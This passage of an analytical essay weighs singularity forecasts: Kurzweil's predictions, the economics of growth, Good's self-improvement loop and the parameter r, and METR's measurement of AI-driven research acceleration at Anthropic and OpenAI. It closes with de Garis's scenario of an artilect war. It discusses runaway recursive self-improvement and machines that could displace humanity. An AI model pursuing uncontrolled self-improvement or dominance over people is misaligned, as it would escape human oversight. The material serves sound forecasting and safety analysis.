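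Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as they feared. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which he assigned perhaps half to the brain, and the brain builds its enormous structure by repeating a limited number of patterns. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. His example was a standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about another 43,000 times faster.

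The argument from the genome is weak because short instructions can produce something that is hard to understand. A few lines of code, for example, can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them. But Allen and Greaves were also wrong about what AI would need. Researchers built today's systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, with little help from neuroscience and without a theory of the mind. The complexity brake may still hold for the brain itself. That would matter a good deal for Kurzweil's plan to merge people with machines, which requires engineers to work on brains directly.

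### The plot of milestones

Kurzweil applies the law to biological evolution as well as to technology. His evidence is a plot of major events, from the origin of life through the first cities to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking from billions of years to a few decades or less.

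Critics objected that Kurzweil had picked events that fit the trend. There is no rule for what counts as one milestone, and anyone who counts the whole Cambrian explosion as one point and the telephone as another has already put some acceleration into the data. Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, and they showed the same trend.

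Using other authors' lists answers the charge that Kurzweil chose the events himself, but all the authors shared a bias towards the recent past, which people know in more detail and care about more. Suppose each event on a list lies half as far back as the one before, at a billion years ago, 500 million, 250 million and so on, down to about one year. The gap to the next event is always half the time remaining to the present, so plotting the gaps against time before the present gives a straight line. Anyone whose interest in the past faded with distance in this way would produce the same line, whatever had happened. A scholar who drew up such a list in 1880 would have found history accelerating towards 1880.

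Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had gathered many of the lists, drew a different conclusion from them. He combined them into 28 milestones and assumed that each was equally important. He defined importance as the complexity an event added multiplied by the time until the next event, so a milestone followed by a shorter gap must have added more complexity. Both an exponential and an S-curve can describe the resulting series.

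Modis preferred the S-curve and placed its midpoint near the end of the twentieth century. Complexity would grow fastest around then, and later milestones would come decades apart, at lengthening intervals. On the exponential curve, another milestone was due by about 2010, with several more soon afterwards. Both predictions are hard to judge because there is no test for whether a recent event ranks with the invention of writing. The S-curve is also based on the lists of milestones, so it has all their weaknesses, and recent progress in AI makes a peak in the 1990s look doubtful. Modis mainly showed that the milestones cannot be used to choose between the two curves, so they add little to the evidence from computing.

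### Growth and productivity

If technology were accelerating in every field, economic growth should eventually accelerate too. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

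Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explained why cheap computing need not speed up the economy. Consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other things. If it replaces them easily, spending shifts towards the fast-improving part of the economy, which raises overall growth. If it does not, computing becomes almost irrelevant even as its price approaches zero, and growth depends on whatever remains scarce.

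Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year and applied seven tests to US data. Five were negative. Among other things, productivity and wages were not accelerating, and the prices of capital goods were not falling faster relative to wages. The other two were positive: the share of income going to the owners of capital was rising, and so was the share of information technology and intellectual property in the capital stock. When he extended these two trends, he found that they would take about a century to reach the level at which growth takes off in his model.

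The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates and extends this exercise. In July 2026 it rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The strong ones were again capital's share of income and information capital (software and research as a share of all business assets). Output growth and productivity growth were both neutral. Eleven years after Nordhaus's paper, the composition of the economy is still changing in the direction he described, but growth is not accelerating.

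Figures from late 2026 are consistent with this. Axios reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI infrastructure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier, a respectable increase but at the low end of the range for the past two years. One good quarter proves little. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to recent growth and found that even 5% would be within the normal range, but 10% would be far outside it.

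Kurzweil answered in 2024 that the statistics miss most of the gains. A smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, although it is vastly more powerful than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student, and many digital services are free. He valued the time Americans spent on Facebook at the minimum wage and calculated a benefit of $287 billion for 2020, which is less than 1.5% of the country's output that year.

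Nordhaus had already looked at this objection. Businesses buy most information technology, and its benefits should show up in the measured output of businesses such as airlines and shops. Consumers' purchases of it come to only about 2.5% of GDP. He concluded that even if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, the error for the whole economy would be 0.025% a year. The correct figure is 0.25%, which is 10% of 2.5%. That would add noticeably to productivity growth of one or two per cent, but it is far too small to hide a singularity.

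In the blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2005) asked how much more computation people buy when its price falls, a response economists call the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is greater than one, a 10% fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 10%, so computing takes a growing share of the economy and overall growth moves towards the pace of Moore's law. If it is less than one, that share shrinks towards zero, and computers end up doing much the same things as before at almost no cost. Steady growth of around 3% continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which is the knife-edge of the title.

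In 2005, Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one, and he tentatively suggested why it might stay near that value. In weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power. If most problems are like this, exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in what people want from them.

Quiggin returned to the argument as the AI boom grew. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he reposted his old review of Kurzweil and remarked that the 2005 book had previewed nearly all the claims in the current debate. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he judged it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case most of the money going into data centres would be lost.

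The chip figures seem to suggest the opposite. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the price of computing power fell 2.5-fold and the quantity sold rose about 40-fold, which would imply an elasticity of about four if lower prices alone explained the increase. But AI also became much more capable, and companies bought chips in the hope of revenue that had not yet arrived. Quiggin thinks nobody can yet be sure whether the final customers will spend enough to justify those purchases.

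### The forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he scored the first list himself. Of its 147 predictions, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (meaning that they would come true within a year or two), 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups together give the 86% success rate that he and his admirers often quote.

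In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Their ratings were 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

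Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster and a very poor judge of his own accuracy. That seems fair. Kurzweil's success rate was only 30 or 40%, but his predictions were mostly specific claims about the state of technology ten years ahead, and guesses would have been right much less often.

The predictions for 2019 did worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements, raters judged them plainly false more than half the time, and true or weakly true only about a quarter of the time. Kurzweil had expected keyboards and paper books to be rare by 2019. He had also expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In early 2023, the average AI chip was still nearly 300 times short of that.

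Some of Kurzweil's missed predictions were only too early. He predicted that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and lovers. Few people did so then, but many do now. He often predicts where a technology will go better than when it will arrive, as one would expect from someone who takes his dates from a curve that is too steep. But he is best known for his dates, and a pattern of early forecasts is a reason to expect the singularity later than 2045.

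### The 2029 forecast

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 may be an exception to this pattern. Most experts thought the date far too early when he first gave it, but in late 2026 it no longer looks eccentric. Whether the forecast comes true will depend partly on which version of it one uses.

The most precise version of the forecast is Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, made in 2002 for $20,000, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with a computer and three people. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

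AI has already passed easier tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. Participants judged the best model to be the human more often than they chose the actual person. Two hours with a determined expert is a much harder test, because the expert has time to look for gaps in memory, inconsistencies in a life story or suspiciously wide knowledge.

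Kurzweil has also described the 2029 milestone in broader terms. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Read literally, this includes physical work such as repairing a roof, which a text conversation cannot test. In a 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, he defined human-level intelligence as matching the most skilled people in a given domain. He expected AI to achieve this "in most respects" by 2029, perhaps with a few years' delay for abilities such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay. This standard is higher than the Turing test, since few people could meet it in even one domain, but the words "in most respects" make the forecast harder to disprove.

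Some people think the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, because AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. His test is whether people twenty years ago would have seen the news of the past few weeks as the start of a singularity, and he says they would have. AI can pass that test even if every growth statistic is neutral on whether a singularity has begun.

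Forecasts of human-level AI vary widely. The Foundation for American Innovation reported in January 2026 that users' pooled predictions on the website Metaculus put "strong" general AI at 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

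Wording has a large effect on such answers. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although occupations are essentially made up of tasks. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Expert opinion has clearly moved towards Kurzweil, but numbers this unstable cannot confirm or refute a particular year. Most of these questions also concern machines far more capable than his bet requires. A machine could win it for him by keeping up a few long conversations, even if the experts are right about 2050.

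## Artilects: how machine intellects would outgrow human ones

A machine that won Kurzweil's bet for him in 2029 would only match people, whereas an artilect would have vastly greater mental capacities. The two main arguments that machines will get that far concern hardware and design. Hugo de Garis argues that matter can process information far faster than any brain does. I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could build its own successor. De Garis's argument has become less convincing over time, but Good described a process that researchers now try to measure inside AI companies.

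### De Garis's sum

De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, starts with the brain, which has about 10^11 neurons. Each neuron connects to roughly 10^4 others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these figures gives the brain's processing rate:

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits per second

He then imagines a hand-held device that stores one bit on every atom, about 10^24 bits in all. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), the device would by his figures process roughly 10^40 bits a second. The product is actually 10^39, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52 bits a second. This is 10^12 times the hand-held figure, about the ratio in volume between a body a kilometre across and one ten centimetres across. The small machine would exceed the brain's processing rate by a factor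 of 10^24, and the large one by 10^36.

Kurzweil has published several figures for the brain, and they count different things:

| Estimate | Rate per second | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis | 10^16 bits | Signals across all connections |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 calculations | Calculations across all connections |
| Kurzweil, 2005, lower | 10^16 calculations | Enough to match what the brain can do |
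| Kurzweil, 2005, higher | 10^19 calculations | A detailed simulation of every neuron and connection |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 10^14 calculations | The likely maximum for the brain |

The agreement around 10^16 is partly luck. In 2001 Kurzweil gave each neuron a thousand connections, a tenth of de Garis's number, but had each connection perform 200 calculations a second. Taking the lower figure for both quantities gives 10^15, and taking the higher figure for both gives 2 × 10^17. These differences matter little to de Garis's conclusion, which depends on the atomic machine, because 10^40 is far above every estimate in the table.

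De Garis extended Moore's law to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but that machine was not built. A phone with a terabyte of storage, a generous amount for that year, holds 8 × 10^12 bits, about a hundred billion times too few. Ordinary processors run at a few billion cycles a second, several hundred thousand times slower than femtosecond switching.

Heat is a further obstacle. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. A machine that erased 10^40 bits a second would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that an ordinary computer running at this rate would destroy itself, so he relied on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Engineers have built only small demonstrations of reversible computing.

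A missed date does not prove that such machines are impossible, and far more conventional hardware already matches his figure for the brain. At the end of 2025, about $7,000 worth of AI chips could perform 10^16 bit-operations per second by Epoch AI's measure, which counts every bit in each operation.

### Why speed was not enough

De Garis thought an artilect would need more than speed. When he wrote, the top supercomputers were already processing close to 10^16 bits a second, and he called them "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience to use molecule-sized robots to reveal how the brain's circuits produce intelligence, and engineers to copy those circuits. The result would be too complicated to design by hand, so engineers would use genetic algorithms, which improve designs by keeping and varying the best ones. Kurzweil also expected AI to come largely from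 reverse engineering the brain.

Engineers developed today's leading systems differently, without first finding out how a brain reasons. They begin with a large network of simple units, loosely based on an old, simplified picture of neurons. The connections between units start with random strengths. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts that connection's strength slightly. Engineers repeat this over trillions of fragments, then train the network further by rewarding answers that solve problems or that people prefer.

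This removed a step that both men expected to be slow, but AI developers lack the "intelligence theory" that de Garis expected brain research to produce. The theory would have explained why some minds are cleverer than others and how to raise intelligence further. Without it, developers improve their systems largely by trial and error, which requires many experiments and a great deal of computing power.

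In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh adapts an idea of Vinge's to argue that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This objection holds against de Garis's calculation, but it is weaker against machines that learn, because a faster computer can train a larger network on more data. Walsh credits the success of deep learning, the method behind these systems, mostly to bigger networks and data sets. A good learning method can turn processing power into ability, so the quality of the method matters at least as much as the number of operations.

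### Good's loop as a model

If researchers can improve the method, a machine that does research might improve it too, which would start Good's loop. But his argument does not show that each improvement will be as large or as quick as the one before.

Walsh gives an example in which the self-improvement loop runs forever but achieves little. If the first improvement is a gain of 50% and each later one is half the size of the last, intelligence approaches twice its original level but never exceeds it.

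Economists and AI forecasters now use a model that replaces this guess about step sizes with a quantity called r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Quality here means how much useful work the same chips can do. Suppose the software does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

To double software quality once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so it does research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

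2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

With r = 1.3, each doubling needs 1.70 times as much research as the last. Dividing this by two means it takes 0.85 times as long, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though the machines keep improving themselves. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

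| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.1 months | 1.4 months | 2.7 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 26.7 years |

This is the growth equation from the discussion of Kurzweil's law, with an exponent of 2 − 1/r. If r is 1.3, the exponent is 1.23 and the curve reaches infinity, in this example after 3.4 years, though real software would hit a ceiling first. Good's loop therefore leads to an explosion only if r is greater than 1.

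### Estimates of r

If cumulative research on some kind of software doubles while the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third, software quality has grown by 1.6 doublings and r is 1.6. But researchers also had more chips for experiments by the end of such a period, and some of the improvement came from these chips. An estimate of r that credits all of the improvement to research effort will therefore be too high.

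Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI put it at a little over 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good test records. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a median of 1.2 for AI software once AI can do all AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes almost three times as long as the one before at the bottom of that range, and about 0.6 times as long at the top. They estimated about a 60% chance that such software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

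Other technologies are a poor guide to the right value of r. Bloom and colleagues' figures on research productivity, converted to r, give about 5 for transistors on a chip and about 1/3 for the whole US economy. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of forecasts published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. It also notes that significant disagreement remains, which is unsurprising given how uncertain r is.

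### The limit set by computing power

The model assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research output. But AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and twice as many of them would have to share the same chips. Suppose instead that doubling the labour multiplies research output by 2^α, where α is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the one before. If α is one half, an r of 1.3 no longer gives acceleration, because each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. An explosion would then require r to exceed 2.

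The limit can be stricter still if part of the work cannot go faster. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered what happens when AI speeds up coding but everything else remains a strict bottleneck. The total gain is then capped, however fast coding becomes. If coding takes half of researchers' time, for example, making it instantaneous can at most double their output.

The value of α might be higher than it looks, because better researchers choose more informative experiments, try ideas on small models first and notice sooner when a run is failing. But some effects appear only in large models, and reasoning cannot replace a test that takes a month on a hundred thousand chips.

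Fixed hardware also limits self-improvement, since any set of chips has a best possible program. Going further would require designing chips, building factories and generating electricity, all of which are slower than changing software, at least at first. An intelligence explosion confined to software could still leave people far behind before it ended.

### What METR found at Anthropic

No AI company has published a reliable value of r or α for its own research. It is easier to measure whether progress has sped up as AI has taken over more of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

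Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design of METR's study. For eleven weeks between August and October, METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

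The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

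METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Despite this large effect, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

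Outsiders cannot check all of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR also had no control group, such as a similar company without AI assistance.

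Claims about acceleration also depend partly on the choice of scale, since, as Walsh points out, exponential growth becomes linear when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. METR reduced this problem by using one index for both periods. But models are approaching full marks on more of the index's benchmarks, and nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index represents the same gain as a point lower down.

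Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August the company said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

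The speed-up surprised some forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's loop. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He stresses METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

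That finding is important, but one year of faster progress does not show that r is above 1. A tool that made every researcher twice as productive and then never improved would also double the pace of progress, but only once. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising because the tools keep getting better. To tell these cases apart, METR would need to see several rounds of improvement, or the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted.

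### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published more detail about the work itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, measures how its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in:

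| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed over these months, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, eleven times as much as before, though running time is a poor measure of useful output.

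*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Such uneven success makes bottlenecks likely. If agents do the easy parts with almost no human effort, people spend more of their time on the hard parts, which increasingly determine the pace of the work.

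Coming up with ideas may be one of the hard parts of research for AI agents. OpenAI's employees complained about the agents' judgement, and when they looked at a sample of ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

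Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers another measure, the share of research and development that AI leads. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and did not help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, which makes sense if AI also helps with tasks that people lead.

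In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that popular forecasts of self-improvement are far too fast. Extrapolations from benchmarks implied that by September 2026 the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google's (nine minutes). Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark, and real research is messier.

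Naam's argument is strong against anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of everyday work. But Naam's critics have suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks in the data may have been impossible. An 80% threshold is also strict, since an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if its results are quick to check. The low figures make it unlikely that AI could run a research programme unaided now, but they don't measure how much it speeds up the people who run one.

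### Walsh and Thorstad against the explosion

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that it would improve itself in a runaway process. One of the objections he considered strongest was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. He observed that deep learning had improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. This objection is now partly out of date, because people are no longer the only ones who can improve how machines learn. AI systems now write training code, run experiments and contribute ideas for training their successors. Their help is partial and uneven, so the distinction still holds.

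Walsh also objected that human intelligence is nothing special, so runaway growth has no reason to begin when machines reach it. But the loop depends on machines that can do AI research, not on a special level of intelligence, and such machines could arrive before or after ones that match people at everything else. Walsh added that humans might not be clever enough to build a machine that starts the process. The progress of 2026 makes that less likely but does not rule it out.

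His remaining objections are that intelligence may have a ceiling and that some problems are so complex that even exponential growth in computing power will not solve them. Both may be true, but neither rules out artilects. Walsh concedes that people may not be close to any ceiling, and that much of AI finds good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. Those problems are intractable for people too, so a machine could be unable to solve them and still be far better than any mathematician. The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's recent mathematical results makes such a machine easier to imagine.

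The most lasting objection is diminishing returns, which the philosopher David Thorstad develops in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad argues that the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and chips are approaching physical limits. He also argues that vast increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance in fields such as chess.

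The objection about ideas does not refute the model, because r already accounts for it. An r of 1.3 means that each doubling of quality takes 70% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the machines do twice as much research. Thorstad's point does show that acceleration depends on the value of r and does not follow merely from machines designing machines.

The chess example illustrates the problem of scales that Walsh raised, because the return on computing power looks more modest in rating points than in odds of winning. Chess ratings rise steadily as computing power multiplies, but the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten.

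Thorstad's best argument is about bottlenecks. METR saw no clear sign of one at Anthropic, but OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work suggest where one might appear. Nobody has met his demand for evidence of sustained growth either. De Garis's hand-held artilect, with 10^24 times the brain's capacity, would require about 80 doublings, far more than a machine that outclassed every human researcher would need. Nobody has shown that software could supply more than a small fraction of those 80.

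## Rule, work and war in a society with artilects

De Garis's political argument assumes only that machines get cleverer every year and that the public expects them to overtake people. It does not depend on his hand-held artilect, which may never exist. He concludes that these conditions will lead to a war that kills billions in the second half of this century. Kurzweil starts from much the same technology but expects advanced machines to look after people who stay biological.

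### De Garis's road to war

In a draft of his book, de Garis imagines people buying household robots that clean, teach and keep them company, and replacing them every few years with more intelligent models. Owners notice that the robots are catching up with them in intelligence, and start to ask how intelligent the machines should become. By then, robotics is the world's largest industry. The defence ministries of the United States and China each fear that the other will build better robot soldiers, and there is no global state to enforce a halt.

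De Garis uses the term "species dominance" for the resulting dispute over whether humanity should build machines that would replace it as the leading species. He expects it to dominate politics this century, as the question of who should own capital did in the previous two. In his scenario, political parties form around the issue. Assassins kill the heads of companies that build artificial brains, and saboteurs burn robot factories. Finally, the opponents of artilects seize power in a worldwide coup and begin killing the supporters, who have already armed themselves.

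De Garis expected Hollywood films to make species dominance a mainstream issue by 2014, according to Danaylov's *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012). It became one about a decade later, and chatbots and software agents did more to bring this about than household robots. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

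The later steps are less consistent with each other. De Garis thinks nobody can stop the race mainly because states are rivals, yet the coup in his later paper takes over a global government that he thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century. Such a government could forbid artilects and inspect laboratories without a purge.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis's Cosmists want to build artilects. They argue that humans live about eighty years in a universe billions of years old, and that artilects could explore and understand far more of it. Many of them would see the project as a religion compatible with science. They also think curiosity is so deep in human nature that somebody will build artilects anyway.

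In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis values one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so he considers human extinction a smaller tragedy than a failure to build artilects. He admits that this sounds monstrous. This valuation also treats processing speed as a measure of moral worth, but few people would accept that a quick thinker's life counts for more than a slow thinker's.

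Terrans want to forbid artilects, and their case doesn't depend on the machines being hostile. An artilect might care as little about people as people care about mosquitoes, which they swat without hatred even though no twentieth-century engineer could have built one. The Terrans' best argument is that Cosmists would be risking the lives of everyone on Earth, including people who had refused to consent. De Garis adds that artilects would be too complex to predict, because engineers would evolve them rather than design them. Developers train today's models rather than evolve them, but they can't predict a model's behaviour from its design either, so the point still applies.

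Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding hardware to their own brains. They would rather become more intelligent themselves than watch machines do so. Some also propose this as a way to keep the peace, since if everyone became an artilect, nobody would be left to fear them.

Terrans would nevertheless count Cyborgs as enemies. De Garis estimates that a hand-held artilect would be 10^24 times faster than a human brain, so the biological part of a mind that combined the two would do almost none of the thinking. Terrans would see a Cyborg as an artilect with a human face, and Terran parents would be horrified at the thought of their children becoming so alien. De Garis therefore expects the spread of Cyborgs to hasten the war. Kurzweil, who is a Cyborg by de Garis's classification, hopes that merging with machines will keep civilisation human, but in de Garis's account that merger would be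 one of the causes of the war.

This reasoning applies only to extreme enhancement, since someone with a modest memory implant would not resemble an artilect. Cyborgs would be a hard enemy for Terrans to define, because Terrans would have to draw a line somewhere between modest and extreme enhancement, with friends and relatives on both sides of it.

De Garis belongs to two camps. He said in 2001 that he wanted to be the father of the artificial brain but not "the father of gigadeaths", his word for deaths in the billions. He also thought that work on artificial brains should continue for about thirty more years, until around 2031, because the machines would be too useful to suppress.

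### The first strike and the death toll

Terrans could defeat human Cosmists but not artilects, so they would have to attack before artilects existed. Cosmists could foresee this and would prepare, which would give Terrans a reason to attack sooner. Military planners know this incentive to strike first from nuclear strategy, and it is the most plausible part of the argument. But the capitalist and communist superpowers, whose conflict de Garis uses as his model, were in a similar position for decades and never fought each other directly.

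A first strike also makes sense only if Terrans believe that war would stop artilects when laws and treaties could not. War might instead encourage their development, because governments at war would want the most intelligent machines they could get.

The Terrans' arithmetic is also inconsistent. De Garis has them accept the deaths of a few million Cosmists to save billions, but he predicts that the war will kill billions. Suppose ten billion people are alive and the war kills three billion. Counting only those ten billion, the war is worth fighting only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 30 percentage points. Terrans who also cared about future generations might accept a smaller reduction, but they would then have to count the chance that the war would destroy civilisation.

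De Garis bases his death toll on a graph of three past wars. He gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Extending the line to the late twenty-first century gives billions of deaths, but the result depends on which points one uses. The table uses 75 million for the Second World War, dates each war by its final year and assumes steady exponential growth to 2080.

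| Wars used for the trend | Deaths predicted for a war in 2080 |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars and First World War | 2.2 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars and Second World War | 6.6 billion |
| First and Second World Wars | 56 billion |

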